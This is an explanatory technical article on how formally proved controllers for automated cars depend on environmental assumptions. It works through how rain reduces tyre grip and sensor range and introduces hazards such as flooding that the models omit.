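# Controllers built for clear conditions and what happens to them in rain and other changed environments

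## Controllers, guarantees and the conditions they assume

A controller is the rule or program that chooses a system's actions from what it observes. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the software that brakes and accelerates an automated car. Engineers describe the system by its state, a list of quantities that is enough to predict what an action will do. For a car following another, the state might be its own speed, the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. The controller reads the state several times a second and picks an action, such as a braking force, which changes the state. The change also depends on factors the controller does not choose, including tyre grip, radar accuracy and the behaviour of the driver ahead. The environment model is the mathematical description of everything outside the controller, including these factors.

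Where a mistake can kill someone, engineers would like a proof as well as tests. A proof needs a requirement, an exact statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) compares two approaches. Verification checks whether a finished controller, together with a model of the system it controls, meets the requirement. Synthesis uses the model and the requirement to compute a controller that meets it. Engineers call such a controller correct by construction, because the computation that produces it also proves that it meets the requirement.

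### A cruise control that is correct by construction

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows down when its radar detects a car ahead. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, synthesised one. Their model treats the car as a single mass *m* of 1,370 kg on a straight line:

*m* · d*v*/d*t* = *F*w − *F*r

Here *v* is the speed, *F*w the net force of engine and brakes at the wheels, and *F*r the drag and rolling resistance. The controller chooses *F*w between −0.3*mg* and 0.2*mg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The lower limit gives a deceleration of about 2.9 m/s², which is comfortable and much gentler than an emergency stop.

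The requirement comes from an international standard. When the car is behind another, its time headway, which is the gap divided by its own speed, must never fall below one second. If the traffic lets the car settle, it must eventually reach a headway of at least 1.4 seconds, or a speed no higher than the one the driver set. The proof assumes that the car ahead drives at between 0 and 20 m/s, never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², and is the only car in radar range. No controller can prevent a collision if a slow car swerves in directly ahead of a fast one, so the proof covers only cut-ins that leave enough room to respond.

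For the "never" part of the requirement, the program starts with every state in which the headway is acceptable now. It deletes each state from which no permitted force would keep the car in this set half a second later, whatever the car ahead does within its limits. Some states that passed the first check fail once the set is smaller, so the program repeats the check until it deletes no more. Each remaining state has at least one action that keeps the car in the set, and the controller chooses among those actions. The whole calculation, including the eventual targets, took 1 minute 50 seconds on a desktop computer.

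Nilsson and colleagues then ran it again for a more aggressive car ahead, one that might reach 35 m/s and brake at 3 m/s². Changing only these assumptions about the other driver, and not the controlled car or the requirement, made the set of workable states smaller.

### What a guarantee asserts

Let *w* stand for one complete behaviour of the environment, such as every acceleration of the car ahead from the start of the trip to its end. Let *W* be the set of behaviours that the assumptions allow. A guarantee is then a proved statement of this form:

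*For every environment behaviour w in W, the system never enters an unsafe state.*

The theorem does not cover a behaviour outside *W*. The controller may cope with it or may crash, and the proof is valid either way. If the driver ahead of the cruise-controlled car brakes at 6 m/s², the theorem remains true but gives the people in the car no protection. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes the same structure as a contract, which consists of assumptions about the environment and the responsibilities of the design as long as those assumptions hold.

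Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that a safety guarantee only establishes conditions under which a particular system will avoid a specified class of failures. They say that critics who object that formal safety work promises absolute safety, which nobody can deliver, have misread it. This answers the objection, but anyone who claims that the conditions hold on a given road on a given day has to show that they do.

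Engineers can also prove a weaker, probabilistic guarantee that, given a known probability distribution over environment behaviours, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. The system can then fail even when every assumption is true. Hsu and colleagues accept such a guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner but are warier of it for cars, where the events that matter most are often so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

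Some assumptions are implicit in a model's equations and are not listed. The listed assumptions of the cruise-control proof concern the car ahead, but the proof also relies on braking with a force of up to 0.3*mg*. On a level road the tyres can push against the surface with a force of at most μ*mg*, where μ is the friction coefficient, or grip, so this braking needs a μ of at least 0.3. The model does not include μ, so checking the listed assumptions would not reveal this requirement. In a simulated driving test in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a patch of black ice has a μ of 0.25, which is too low for the strongest braking the proof relies on.

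### Safe sets and safety filters

Avoiding unsafe states at this moment is not enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, and no action can save it. What the proof needs is a safe set: the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe under the assumed conditions. Write *F* for the unsafe states, *D* for the disturbances the model allows at each step, and *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) for the state that follows state *x* under action *u* and disturbance *d*. A set Ω is safe if

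- Ω contains no state in *F*, and
- for every *x* in Ω there is an action *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) is again in Ω for every *d* in *D*.

A system that starts in Ω and always takes such an action never leaves Ω, so a claim about all future time reduces to checking a single step.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² in its illustration. A car that can slow at that rate needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so at that speed it is inside the safe set when it is 11 metres from an obstacle and outside it at 9 metres.

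It is usually easy to find a safe set but hard to find one large enough to be useful. A robot that never moves will never hit a fixed obstacle, but as Hsu and colleagues note, customers may not want to keep it. The mathematical object that supports the guarantee is called a certificate, and it can be either the set itself or a function that is non-negative exactly on the set. Researchers increasingly train neural networks to produce such functions. A learned certificate may be unproved, meaning that it has the right form but nobody has shown that the one-step condition holds everywhere it should.

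Engineers can also use a safe set to supervise a controller they have not proved safe. A safety filter is a component that changes a proposed action only when the action would threaten safety. In the simplest version, which Hess and colleagues define, the main controller can act freely inside Ω and a backup controller takes over at the boundary. The main controller can then be a neural network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot in an F-16 who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

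Nilsson and colleagues tried the idea on a crude cruise controller that, without the filter, violated both the force limit and the one-second headway. The filter replaced each unsafe command with the permitted force closest to it in effect, which eliminated both violations. A filter of this kind is as conditional as a synthesised controller, because its safe set comes from the same sort of model. If the model overestimates the road's grip, Ω is too large and the filter intervenes too late.

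### Random, unknown and changing conditions

Much of the theory of control under uncertainty uses the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. Hard braking in the state "close and fast" might lead to "stopped" with probability 0.95 and to "sliding" with probability 0.05. Usually each step also earns a numerical reward. The controller, which this literature calls a policy, chooses each action based on the history so far, and the aim is to maximise the expected reward or the probability of meeting a requirement. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model makes a restrictive assumption by requiring exact transition probabilities, whereas in practice people estimate them from data.

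That assumption fits one kind of uncertainty, a random disturbance within a known model. Wind gusts are the usual example. Nobody can predict the next gust, but the designer knows how often gusts of each strength occur and can allow for them once, in advance.

A condition may instead be fixed but unknown, as when the tyres are either worn or new for the whole trip. More information would resolve this uncertainty, so *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) classes it as epistemic, unlike the randomness of a coin flip. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) models it with several sets of transition probabilities over the same states. One set applies from the start, but the controller cannot observe which.

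A deck of three cards, two of one type and one of the other, illustrates how an agent can learn which environment it is in. The player must guess which type is duplicated and may ask for as many random draws as desired before guessing. A player who begins three-quarters sure that type 2 is duplicated becomes six-sevenths sure after drawing a type 2, but only three-fifths sure after drawing a type 1. With enough draws, the player can make the chance of a wrong guess as small as desired, but never zero. A car approaching an obstacle cannot keep gathering observations indefinitely before it acts. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an agent must act robustly before it has identified its environment.

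Bordais and Raskin also prove a result that is useful for safety. Given a list of possible environments, a designer might judge a controller by its performance in the worst one, or by its average performance weighted by how likely each one is. If the designer requires success with probability one, the two standards are equivalent, provided every environment on the list has positive weight. Whether a controller meets them then depends on which environments are listed, not on their exact weights.

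Finally, a condition may change during operation. In the *Policy Library CBF* test, the road has a μ of 1.0 except for the icy patch, the obstacles stand on the ice, and the friction estimate updates only after the car has entered the patch. Even plentiful evidence from the good road is misleading on the ice. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt, violations may occur before it catches up.

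Confusing these situations can make a calculation badly wrong. Suppose a stop takes ten time steps, the car hits the obstacle only if grip is poor in all ten, and grip is poor 10% of the time overall. If grip varies independently from step to step, the chance of a collision is one in ten billion. If instead one road in ten is slippery from end to end, the chance is one in ten.

In one special case, it makes no difference whether a condition is fixed or changing. Suilen and colleagues report Iyengar's result that controllers without memory, designed against the worst probabilities in a given range, have the same worst-case performance whether an imagined adversary chooses those probabilities once or afresh at every step. The result requires that the adversary's choice for one state and action not limit its choice for another. Rain fits this requirement poorly because it lowers grip at every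 speed and distance together.

### Why every guarantee has an edge

The disturbance set *W* has to exclude something to be useful. Hsu and colleagues note that a model of this kind can fit any recorded history if its disturbance is free enough to allow any next state. Such a model is never wrong, but nobody can prove a controller safe in it.

Computing time is also a limit. Besides their fast method, Nilsson and colleagues tried one that divides the states into a grid, with a spacing of 0.5 in each of three variables. The grid had about 1.2 million points. Building the table of possible moves between them took 70 hours, and the main part of the synthesis took another 18. Adding road grip as a fourth variable, with only ten levels, would increase the grid to nearly 12 million points. The commercial simulator in which they tested the finished controllers has more than 30 continuous variables,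 far too many for such a grid.

Engineers therefore leave things out of their models, and some omissions do less damage than others. For their fast method, Nilsson and colleagues replaced the true drag curve with a straight line and reserved enough engine force to cover the largest possible error, so the proof for the simplified car also holds for the car with the full drag curve. For simplicity, they also ignored measurement delays and sensor noise, but they left no margin to cover these. They think a proof of this kind lets engineers use testing to check whether the model is valid instead of looking for mistakes in the control logic. Fremont and colleagues found a reason to make that check when they repeated simulated tests of an automated car on a real track. The broad behaviour agreed, but the paths the car took differed significantly.

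Recent work tries to use weaker assumptions. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) models the environment as having its own state, driven by disturbances whose distribution and bounds are unknown. In return, the method allows a prescribed probability of failure over a limited time, and it computes the limits on the controller's actions from samples. The designer no longer has to specify how hard the car ahead can brake, but must collect samples that resemble the traffic and weather the car will meet.

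## What rain does to a guarantee proved for a dry road

An automated car drives along a straight, level road towards a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down lorry. Its controller waits until the gap has shrunk to a trigger distance and then brakes as hard as the tyres allow. An engineer can prove that the car stops in time from three premises:

1. The friction coefficient μ is at least some value μ0.
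2. The car detects every obstacle at a distance of *R* or more, and *R* is at least as long as the trigger distance.
3. Every hazard on the road is in the model.

Rain can make each of these assumptions false. An environmental shift is a difference between the conditions a designer assumed and the conditions the system meets, and rain produces shifts in different parts of the mathematics. Less grip is a shift in dynamics. It changes the function *f* that gives the next state, so the same brake command slows the car less. Poorer vision is a shift in sensing. It reduces how much of the state the controller can observe without changing how the car moves. If the road has a hazard that the model omits, the shift is in the model's structure, because the list of state variables or the set of unsafe states is incomplete.

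### Stopping distance

A delay τ passes between the moment the gap reaches the trigger distance and the moment the brakes bite, and in that time the car covers *v*τ. The tyres then push against the road with a force of at most μ*mg*. Over a braking distance *s* this force removes an energy of μ*mgs*, and it has to remove all the car's kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The mass cancels, which leaves *s* = *v*²/(2μ*g*) and a total stopping distance of

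*D* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2μ*g*)

At 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car travels 12.5 metres before the brakes engage. With a μ of 0.8, a typical figure for dry asphalt, braking adds 39.8 metres, for a total of 52.3 metres. If μ falls to 0.5, braking adds 63.7 metres and the total rises to 76.2 metres.

Suppose the designer chose μ0 = 0.8 and set the trigger distance at 52.3 metres. Rain lowers μ to 0.5, but the controller does not measure grip and still waits for 52.3 metres. After the delay, 39.8 metres remain. In that distance dry tyres would remove all the kinetic energy, and wet tyres remove five-eighths of it. Since speed varies with the square root of energy, the car hits the obstacle at

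*v* √(1 − μwet/μdry) = 25 × √0.375 = 15.3 m/s

That is 55 km/h. The delay does not appear in the formula because the car travels the same distance during it on both roads. Because of the square root, even a small error in the assumed grip greatly affects the impact speed. The car hits at 7.9 m/s if grip is 10% below the assumed value, and at 2.5 m/s if it is only 1% below.

The grip a proof requires depends on the manoeuvre. Nilsson and colleagues' cruise control needs a μ of only 0.3, so it can still brake as hard as it needs to on a road with a μ of 0.5. The emergency stop uses all the available grip, so any loss of grip lengthens the stop.

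### Friction on dry, wet and icy roads

Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, measured grip with an ordinary car on public roads in and around Berlin. At each of 32 points, the driver braked hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system. The car then slowed as fast as its tyres allowed, so its deceleration divided by *g* gave μ. From 2,080 such stops, they report values of 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and 0.67 to 0.99 on dry concrete. Across dry, moist and wet roads, μ ranged from 0.5 to 1.05.

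A μ0 of 0.8 is too high even for some dry roads. On dry asphalt with a μ of 0.66, the car in the example needs 60.8 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10.5 m/s.

Other sources give lower figures for wet roads. *Trajectory Tracking Control of High-Speed Vehicles on Wet and Slippery Roads* (2025) gives 0.65 to 0.85 for normal roads and 0.2 to 0.4 for wet and slippery ones. Guo simulated braking with single values from earlier literature in a Delft master's thesis, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* (2025). *A fuzzy system for detection of road slipperiness in Arctic snowy conditions* (2025) reports measurements for ice and snow, made by sliding a block over the surface. The last column below applies the stopping-distance formula to each value, at 25 m/s with the same half-second delay.

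| Surface | Published μ | Source and basis | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | Müller and Müller, car braking tests | 43–61 m |
| Dry, moist or wet road | 0.5–1.05 | Müller and Müller, car braking tests | 43–76 m |
| Road in rain | 0.40 | Guo, value for simulation | 92 m |
| Wet and slippery road | 0.2–0.4 | *Trajectory Tracking Control*, general range | 92–172 m |
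| Fresh snow | 0.21–0.22 | *A fuzzy system*, sliding block | 157–164 m |
| Ice | 0.18 | Guo, value for simulation | 189 m |
| Black ice | 0.10–0.15 | *A fuzzy system*, sliding block | 225–331 m |

The Berlin values are better evidence than the sliding-block values because they come from a real car, and a sliding block is a poor substitute for a rolling tyre. Müller and Müller warn, though, that the Berlin values hold only for the tyres they fitted. The 0.5 in the running example is the lowest value in the Berlin range and lies above the wet-road figures from the other sources, so it represents a fairly mild loss of grip.

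A designer can't reliably take μ0 from a road authority's survey, because Müller and Müller found that standard survey methods predict braking poorly. Readings from a pendulum that drags a rubber block across the wetted surface were almost unrelated to a car's grip on dry roads (a correlation of 0.07) and only weakly related on wet ones (0.34). A truck that pulls an angled test wheel over a wetted track did better, with a correlation of 0.61 when the truck and the car tested the same points under the same conditions.

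Some designs include an explicit assumption about grip. The emergency-braking system in *Autonomous emergency braking optimal coordination control strategy for commercial buses* (2026) can demand a deceleration of 0.6*g*, and the time thresholds at which it warns and brakes stay fixed while the friction coefficient μ is 0.6 or more. Below that, it multiplies them by 0.6/μ, so they double at a μ of 0.3. This scaling matches the physics, because the time needed to stop from speed *v* is *v*/(μ*g*), but the system needs a value for μ to apply it.

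Tyres need grip for steering as well as braking. Müller and Müller define the friction coefficient μ from the combined horizontal force, which includes the braking force along the tyre and the cornering force across it. If cornering uses 0.3, a dry road with a μ of 0.8 has √(0.8² − 0.3²) = 0.74 left for braking, and a wet road with a μ of 0.5 has 0.40. Rain therefore cuts the available braking by 46% in the bend, compared with 38% on a straight road.

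### Grip that falls with speed

The stopping-distance formula treats μ as constant throughout the stop. This is reasonable on dry asphalt, where, according to Lex (2015) in *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, the effect of speed on available grip can be ignored up to about 40 m/s. Lex writes that on wet roads, grip depends on speed. TRL, a British transport research organisation, collected about 2,000 friction measurements at 133 sites, at speeds from 20 to 130 km/h, and found that friction fell as speed rose.

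In an invented example, μ on a wet road falls linearly from 0.70 near standstill to 0.45 at 25 m/s. Integrating over a full stop from 25 m/s gives a braking distance of 60.4 metres. An engineer who measured grip at walking pace and used 0.70 throughout would calculate 45.5 metres, which is about 15 metres too short. Using the lowest value, 0.45, gives 70.8 metres, which is longer than necessary but safe.

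On a wet road, grip falls with speed because the tyre has less time to push water out of the way. Fichtinger, Bardos and colleagues (2022) divide the patch where the tyre meets the road into zones. At the front, the tyre pushes most of the water sideways or into the tread grooves. Behind that, a thin film remains, and at the back the rubber touches the road as if it were dry. As speed rises, the water reaches further back and the dry zone shrinks, so the tyre's overall grip declines gradually.

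Aquaplaning is the end of this process, when no dry contact remains. The NASA engineer Walter Horne explained the mechanism in 1966. Horne (1966), in *Interactions Between a Pneumatic Tire and a Pavement Surface*, wrote that the pressure of the water against the tyre rises with the square of speed. At a critical speed it equals the pressure between tyre and ground, which is roughly the tyre's inflation pressure, and the tyre then rides on the water. Vilsan, Sandu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Real-Time Hydroplaning Risk Estimation Using an Intelligent Tire System*, give the lifting force as

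*F* = ½ *C* ρ *A* *v*²

where ρ is the density of water (about 1,000 kg/m³), *A* the contact area and *C* a lift coefficient, which earlier tests put at 0.7 over a wide range of speeds, loads and pressures. Setting *F* equal to the load *pA* that a tyre at pressure *p* carries gives a critical speed of √(2*p*/(*C*ρ)). For the 280 kPa of the tyre that Vilsan and colleagues tested, this is 28.3 m/s. For a softer tyre at 220 kPa it is 25.1 m/s, almost exactly the speed of the car in the running example.

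The calculation assumes enough water to fill the space under the tyre, but roads are rarely that wet. Vilsan and colleagues cite records from 587 road weather stations in Germany in which nearly 99% of water films were no more than 1 mm deep. Deeper films tend to come with intense summer storms. Horne noted that once the water is deeper than the tread grooves, a grooved tyre at high speed behaves like a smooth one.

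Partial loss of contact is much more common. Vilsan and colleagues put a force sensor in one groove of a part-worn tyre and drove on a Virginia highway in light to moderate rain, on a water film they estimated to be 0.2 to 0.3 mm deep. From the sensor readings, they calculated the water the tyre was clearing as a share of the most it could clear before aquaplaning. The average was 12.6% at 45 mph and 21.3% at 65 mph. The tyre was well short of aquaplaning in these conditions, but deeper water, a more worn tread or a higher speed would each reduce the margin.

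### Following a car that has also lost grip

A moving car ahead changes the problem, because it too needs distance to stop. Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, is a set of minimum rules for road users from which engineers can prove that collisions will not occur. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, write its safe following distance as

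*d* = max(0, *v*own²/(2*b*min) − *v*ahead²/(2*b*max))

Here *b*max is the hardest the car ahead might brake, and *b*min is the gentler braking the following car can count on. In the worst case the car ahead brakes at *b*max, and the gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' braking distances. This version leaves out reaction time, so the calculations below add the *v*τ term from the stopping distance.

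Rain lengthens both cars' braking distances, but the increases do not generally cancel when each car's braking limit is a fixed share of the available grip. Suppose both travel at 25 m/s, the car ahead can use all the grip (*b*max = μ*g*), and the following car can count on only three-quarters of it (*b*min = 0.75μ*g*), perhaps because its tyres are older. Both braking distances are proportional to 1/μ, so the difference between them is too. When μ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, that difference grows by a factor of 1.6, from 13.3 to 21.2 metres. With the 12.5 metres for reaction, the required gap rises from 25.8 to 33.7 metres. At equal speeds, the increases cancel only if the braking limits are also equal, and the reaction distance alone is then enough at any μ.

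Grip can also differ between the two cars. If the car ahead reaches a well-drained stretch with a μ of 0.8 while the following car is still on a wet one with a μ of 0.5, the required gap is 57.6 metres, more than twice the dry figure.

Comfort limits on braking can reverse the result. If the following car brakes at no more than 0.3*g*, as in Nilsson and colleagues' cruise control, a μ of 0.5 does not weaken its braking. It does weaken the emergency braking of the car ahead, so the formula's required gap falls from 78.9 metres on the dry road to 55.0 on the wet one. A designer who accepts the shorter gap is relying on the car ahead having poor grip. A proof of safe following therefore needs an upper limit on the grip of the car ahead as well as a lower limit on the grip of the following car.

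### Cameras, lidar and radar in rain

The second premise concerns *R*, the distance at which the car detects an obstacle. Automated cars use cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Reading the Fog* (2026) defines lidar's maximum detection range as the farthest distance at which the sensor still registers a real object in the current weather. Weather can therefore change *R*, even if a guarantee treats it as a constant. According to *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025), bad weather shortens lidar's range, weakens returns from real objects, and adds false points from drops, flakes or fog.

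Measuring these effects outdoors takes a long time because heavy rain can't be scheduled. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) ran a test site in England from January 2022 to March 2024. They pointed fixed sensors at fixed targets up to 250 metres away and recorded the weather with instruments around the site. Their detailed rain results come from one day, 20 October 2022, when a violent burst of rain peaked at 112 mm per hour and was followed by hours of lighter rain.

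During the burst, the radar return from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to one-hundredth of its usual power, and the target almost disappeared. Some hail fell too, so rain may not account for all of the loss. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a 20-decibel loss is equivalent to moving the target about 3.2 times as far away in clear air. Lighter rain had far less effect. Over the day, the return fell by about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain per hour, so rain at 10 mm per hour weakens the return about as much as moving the target a tenth further away.

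The camera results followed the rain rate less closely. Smith and colleagues measured sharpness by the finest pattern that kept half its contrast in the image. In the first event, sharpness fell as the rain grew heavier, although the heaviest rain came before sunrise, when it was too dark for the camera to record much. In the second event, the rain stayed below 7 mm per hour, and the image remained sharp for about half an hour. Then drops formed on the window of the camera's housing, and at times sharpness fell below the values from the heavier rain. All three kinds of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet. The sensors were stationary, and drops may behave differently on a moving car, but the result suggests that a rain gauge alone cannot determine *R*.

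In the heavy burst of rain, the lidar reflection weakened but the number of points on the target rose, possibly because the target's wet surface scattered more light. In the lighter rain, the strength of the reflection did not correlate strongly with either the rain rate or the visibility. The targets were highly reflective and less than 50 metres away, so they were easier to detect than a dark car at 100 metres would be.

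Tests with artificial rain give conflicting results for lidar as well. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, rain of up to 50 mm per hour steadily reduced the number of lidar points. In another, the number fell at medium to high rain rates but partly recovered at 120 mm per hour, which the experimenters attributed to a change of nozzles. In a third, rain hardly affected the number. The results conflict partly because artificial rain can differ from its nominal rate and vary from place to place. At one German facility, a setting of 50 mm per hour produced an average of 31.2, and at a French one, a setting of 175 produced 139. Xia and colleagues measured their own artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that one path through it was equivalent to 11.5 mm of real rain per hour and another to 8.3.

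Weaker signals matter to the proof only through their effect on detection. Guo tested detection in a driving simulator, using camera images of a red saloon car up to 120 metres away in fog, in rain and on wet roads, by day and by night. A detector trained on simulated bad weather on the same maps first recognised the car at 65 metres on average, compared with 54 metres on unfamiliar maps. A detector trained only on a public collection of ordinary photographs averaged 42 metres. On rainy or wet nights, which gave the worst results, the three distances were about 40, 35 and 20 to 25 metres. Wet roads made detection harder even after the simulated rain had stopped, which Guo attributes partly to reflections of street lamps and headlights on the water.

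The simulator has its own rain scale, so these distances do not correspond to any particular rainfall. But they are short compared with the 76.2 metres the example car needs to stop on a wet road. If the car can see only 40 metres ahead and μ is 0.5, it has to stay below 17.5 m/s to be able to stop within that distance.

Detectors also miss some objects entirely. In 2018 Michigan State University researchers simulated rain of varying intensity, up to a blinding storm. According to The Truth About Cars' *Michigan Testing Shows Fairly Innocuous Weather Baffles Self-driving Car Systems*, algorithms missed as many as 20% of objects at a tenth of the worst intensity and 40% at three-tenths. Detectors have improved since, but the result exposes a weakness in the second premise, that the car detects every obstacle at a distance of *R* or more. An average detection distance does not establish that.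 The problem also occurs outside simulators, and US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

Radar is the usual answer. Gadd recommends it in *Handling change during operation* because lighting does not affect it and its long wavelength works well in most weather. But *Development of Low-Cost Single-Chip Automotive 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2025) reports that in heavy rain such a radar often detects raindrops as targets and may raise alarms continuously on an empty road. A false alarm does not break the second premise, but a car that brakes for raindrops endangers the traffic behind it. One remedy is to wait for several consistent detections before braking. If that adds 0.3 seconds to the delay, a car at 25 m/s travels another 7.5 metres, and its stopping distance on the wet road increases from 76.2 to 83.7 metres.

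### Two harmless changes that cause a crash together

The controller with a fixed trigger distance gains nothing from seeing further than 52.3 metres. A more cautious controller brakes as soon as it detects the obstacle, so it can use a long view to make up for poor grip. It stops in time whenever *D* is no greater than *R*. Solving *D* = *R* for speed gives the fastest safe approach:

*v*safe = −μ*g*τ + √((μ*g*τ)² + 2μ*gR*)

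Suppose, for illustration, that the car detects obstacles at 100 metres in clear weather and at 60 metres in rain. These are the highest safe speeds for each combination of grip and detection distance:

| | *R* = 100 m | *R* = 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.8 | 35.9 m/s | 27.0 m/s |
| μ = 0.5 | 29.0 m/s | 21.9 m/s |

At 25 m/s, the car can stop in time if rain reduces only the grip, since it needs 76.2 metres and has 100. It can also stop in time if rain reduces only the view, since it needs 52.3 metres and has 60. When rain reduces both, the car needs 76.2 metres but has only 60, and it hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. To stop in time in that case, it must approach at no more than about 21.9 m/s, or 79 km/h.

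The car would pass a test on a wet track in clear air and another on a dry track with a partly blocked sensor. Neither test would reveal the problem, which arises when poor grip and poor vision together use up the same safety margin. Rain tends to bring both at once. In Guo's wet nights, for example, the water that shortened the camera's view would also make a real road more slippery. Multiplying the probabilities of poor grip and poor vision would therefore be a mistake. If each occurs on 10% of trips and the same rain always causes both, they coincide on 10% of trips, whereas multiplying gives 1%.

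### Standing water

The third premise can fail even when the tyres grip well and the sensors work properly. Suppose the road dips under a railway bridge and rain has filled the dip with water too deep to cross. The stationary-obstacle model has two state variables, the gap and the speed, and its only unsafe states are those in which the gap reaches zero while the car is still moving. A car that drives into the water at walking pace, with no lorry in sight, never enters one of these states.

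Lowering the friction coefficient μ does not keep the car out of a flood. In the equations, μ affects only the stopping distance, and the car brakes only when it nears something the model counts as an obstacle. The model does not count the flood as one, so with μ set to 0.1 the car brakes earlier for a broken-down lorry but still drives into the water. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has had to recall its software over flooded roads.

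Aquaplaning reduces the force between tyre and road, so a model can include it by letting μ fall with speed and water depth. But deep water can stall or float a car at any speed, and to represent that, the model needs a new state variable for the depth of the water ahead and a new set of unsafe states where the water is too deep for the car to cross. The controller also needs an observation that distinguishes deep water from a shallow puddle, and the two may look much the same from above.

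A simpler repair is to treat the water as a stationary obstacle. The stopping proof then applies unchanged, provided the car recognises the flood at a distance of *R* or more. The difficulty is sensing which water to stop for, because stopping for every wet patch would make the car useless in rain, and ignoring all water would leave the original fault in place.

A computer-checked proof has the same limit. Kobayashi and colleagues used Event-B, a formal modelling language, to prove that a car can pull over safely to a chosen spot. The environment in their example contains three other vehicles, a lane for each, a range of speeds and the assumption that none of them accelerates or brakes. For the final stop, the proof requires the distance to the target to be at least *v*²/(2*b*min), which is the braking term of the running example with grip implicit in the constant *b*min. Rain that weakens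 the brakes would make *b*min wrong, and an engineer could correct it, but could not correct a value for water on the road because the example has no symbol for it.

A model can also omit an effect that matters only in bad conditions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, note that designers of lane-keeping systems usually assume a constant forward speed and a linear tyre model, in which the sideways force grows in proportion to the angle between the wheel's heading and its actual motion. On wet or icy roads, the force may instead reach a maximum, and braking and steering begin to affect each other. The linear model has no maximum force, so changing its slope cannot make it accurate for both gentle and violent steering. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a model that includes the maximum and the interaction between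 braking and steering.

### Whether the original proof was wrong

The dry-road theorem remains true even though the car hits the lorry at 15.3 m/s. The wet road makes its first premise false, so the theorem no longer applies, just as the cruise-control theorem does not apply when the driver ahead brakes too hard. Whoever allowed the car to drive there at that speed relied on a separate claim, that the road had a μ of at least 0.8 that day, and that claim was false.

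The cautious controller brakes when it first sees the obstacle at 100 metres, so it still stops on the wet road, with 23.8 metres to spare. The dry-road theorem does not cover this stop, but another theorem does, assuming a μ0 of 0.5 and a detection distance of at least 76.2 metres. Applying that theorem requires separate evidence about the road, and its guarantee would not hold on ice.

Nothing in the controller's calculations shows that the dry-road theorem has stopped applying. Its certificate could be the gap minus the stopping distance, which is non-negative exactly when the car can still stop. When the car is travelling at 25 m/s and is 60 metres from the lorry, a certificate computed with a μ of 0.8 is +7.7 metres, and the controller does not brake. With the road's actual μ of 0.5, the certificate is −16.2 metres, and the car can no longer stop in time.

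## How much change a guarantee survives

The dry-road theorem does not apply in rain, but the car still has a controller, which may or may not stop it in time. How the controller behaves in rain depends partly on what the designer required of it.

### What a specification requires once an assumption fails

Designers who use synthesis usually write the requirement as an implication: if the assumptions hold, then the car is safe. An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If the assumption is that μ is at least 0.8, a controller that brakes perfectly on dry roads but never brakes in rain satisfies the specification. A controller that also brakes as well as possible in rain satisfies it too, so a synthesis program may return either one.

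In the standard form, given by Pandya and Wakankar (2019) in *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, the commitment (their term for the requirement) must have held at every step so far if the assumption has. After a single violation of the assumption, the controller therefore never has to meet the commitment again. If the assumption is a dry road and the car crosses one wet patch at the start of a trip, the controller has no requirement to meet on the fifty dry kilometres that follow.

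### A proof in which the obstacle moves aside

A designer can also write an assumption that allows a faulty controller to be proved safe. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) found this error in a problem very similar to the running example, where a car must stop for a stationary obstacle. In the extreme case, the car never brakes, but the model keeps moving the obstacle out of its way.

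Their worked example is less obvious. At the start of each one-second period, the environment model sets the obstacle's position, the ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either passes the request on or brakes fully. The environment assumption is that the gap between the car and the obstacle is at least *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the car's speed and *b* is a deceleration the car can reliably achieve. This seems harmless, because no controller can stop in time for an obstacle that appears any closer.

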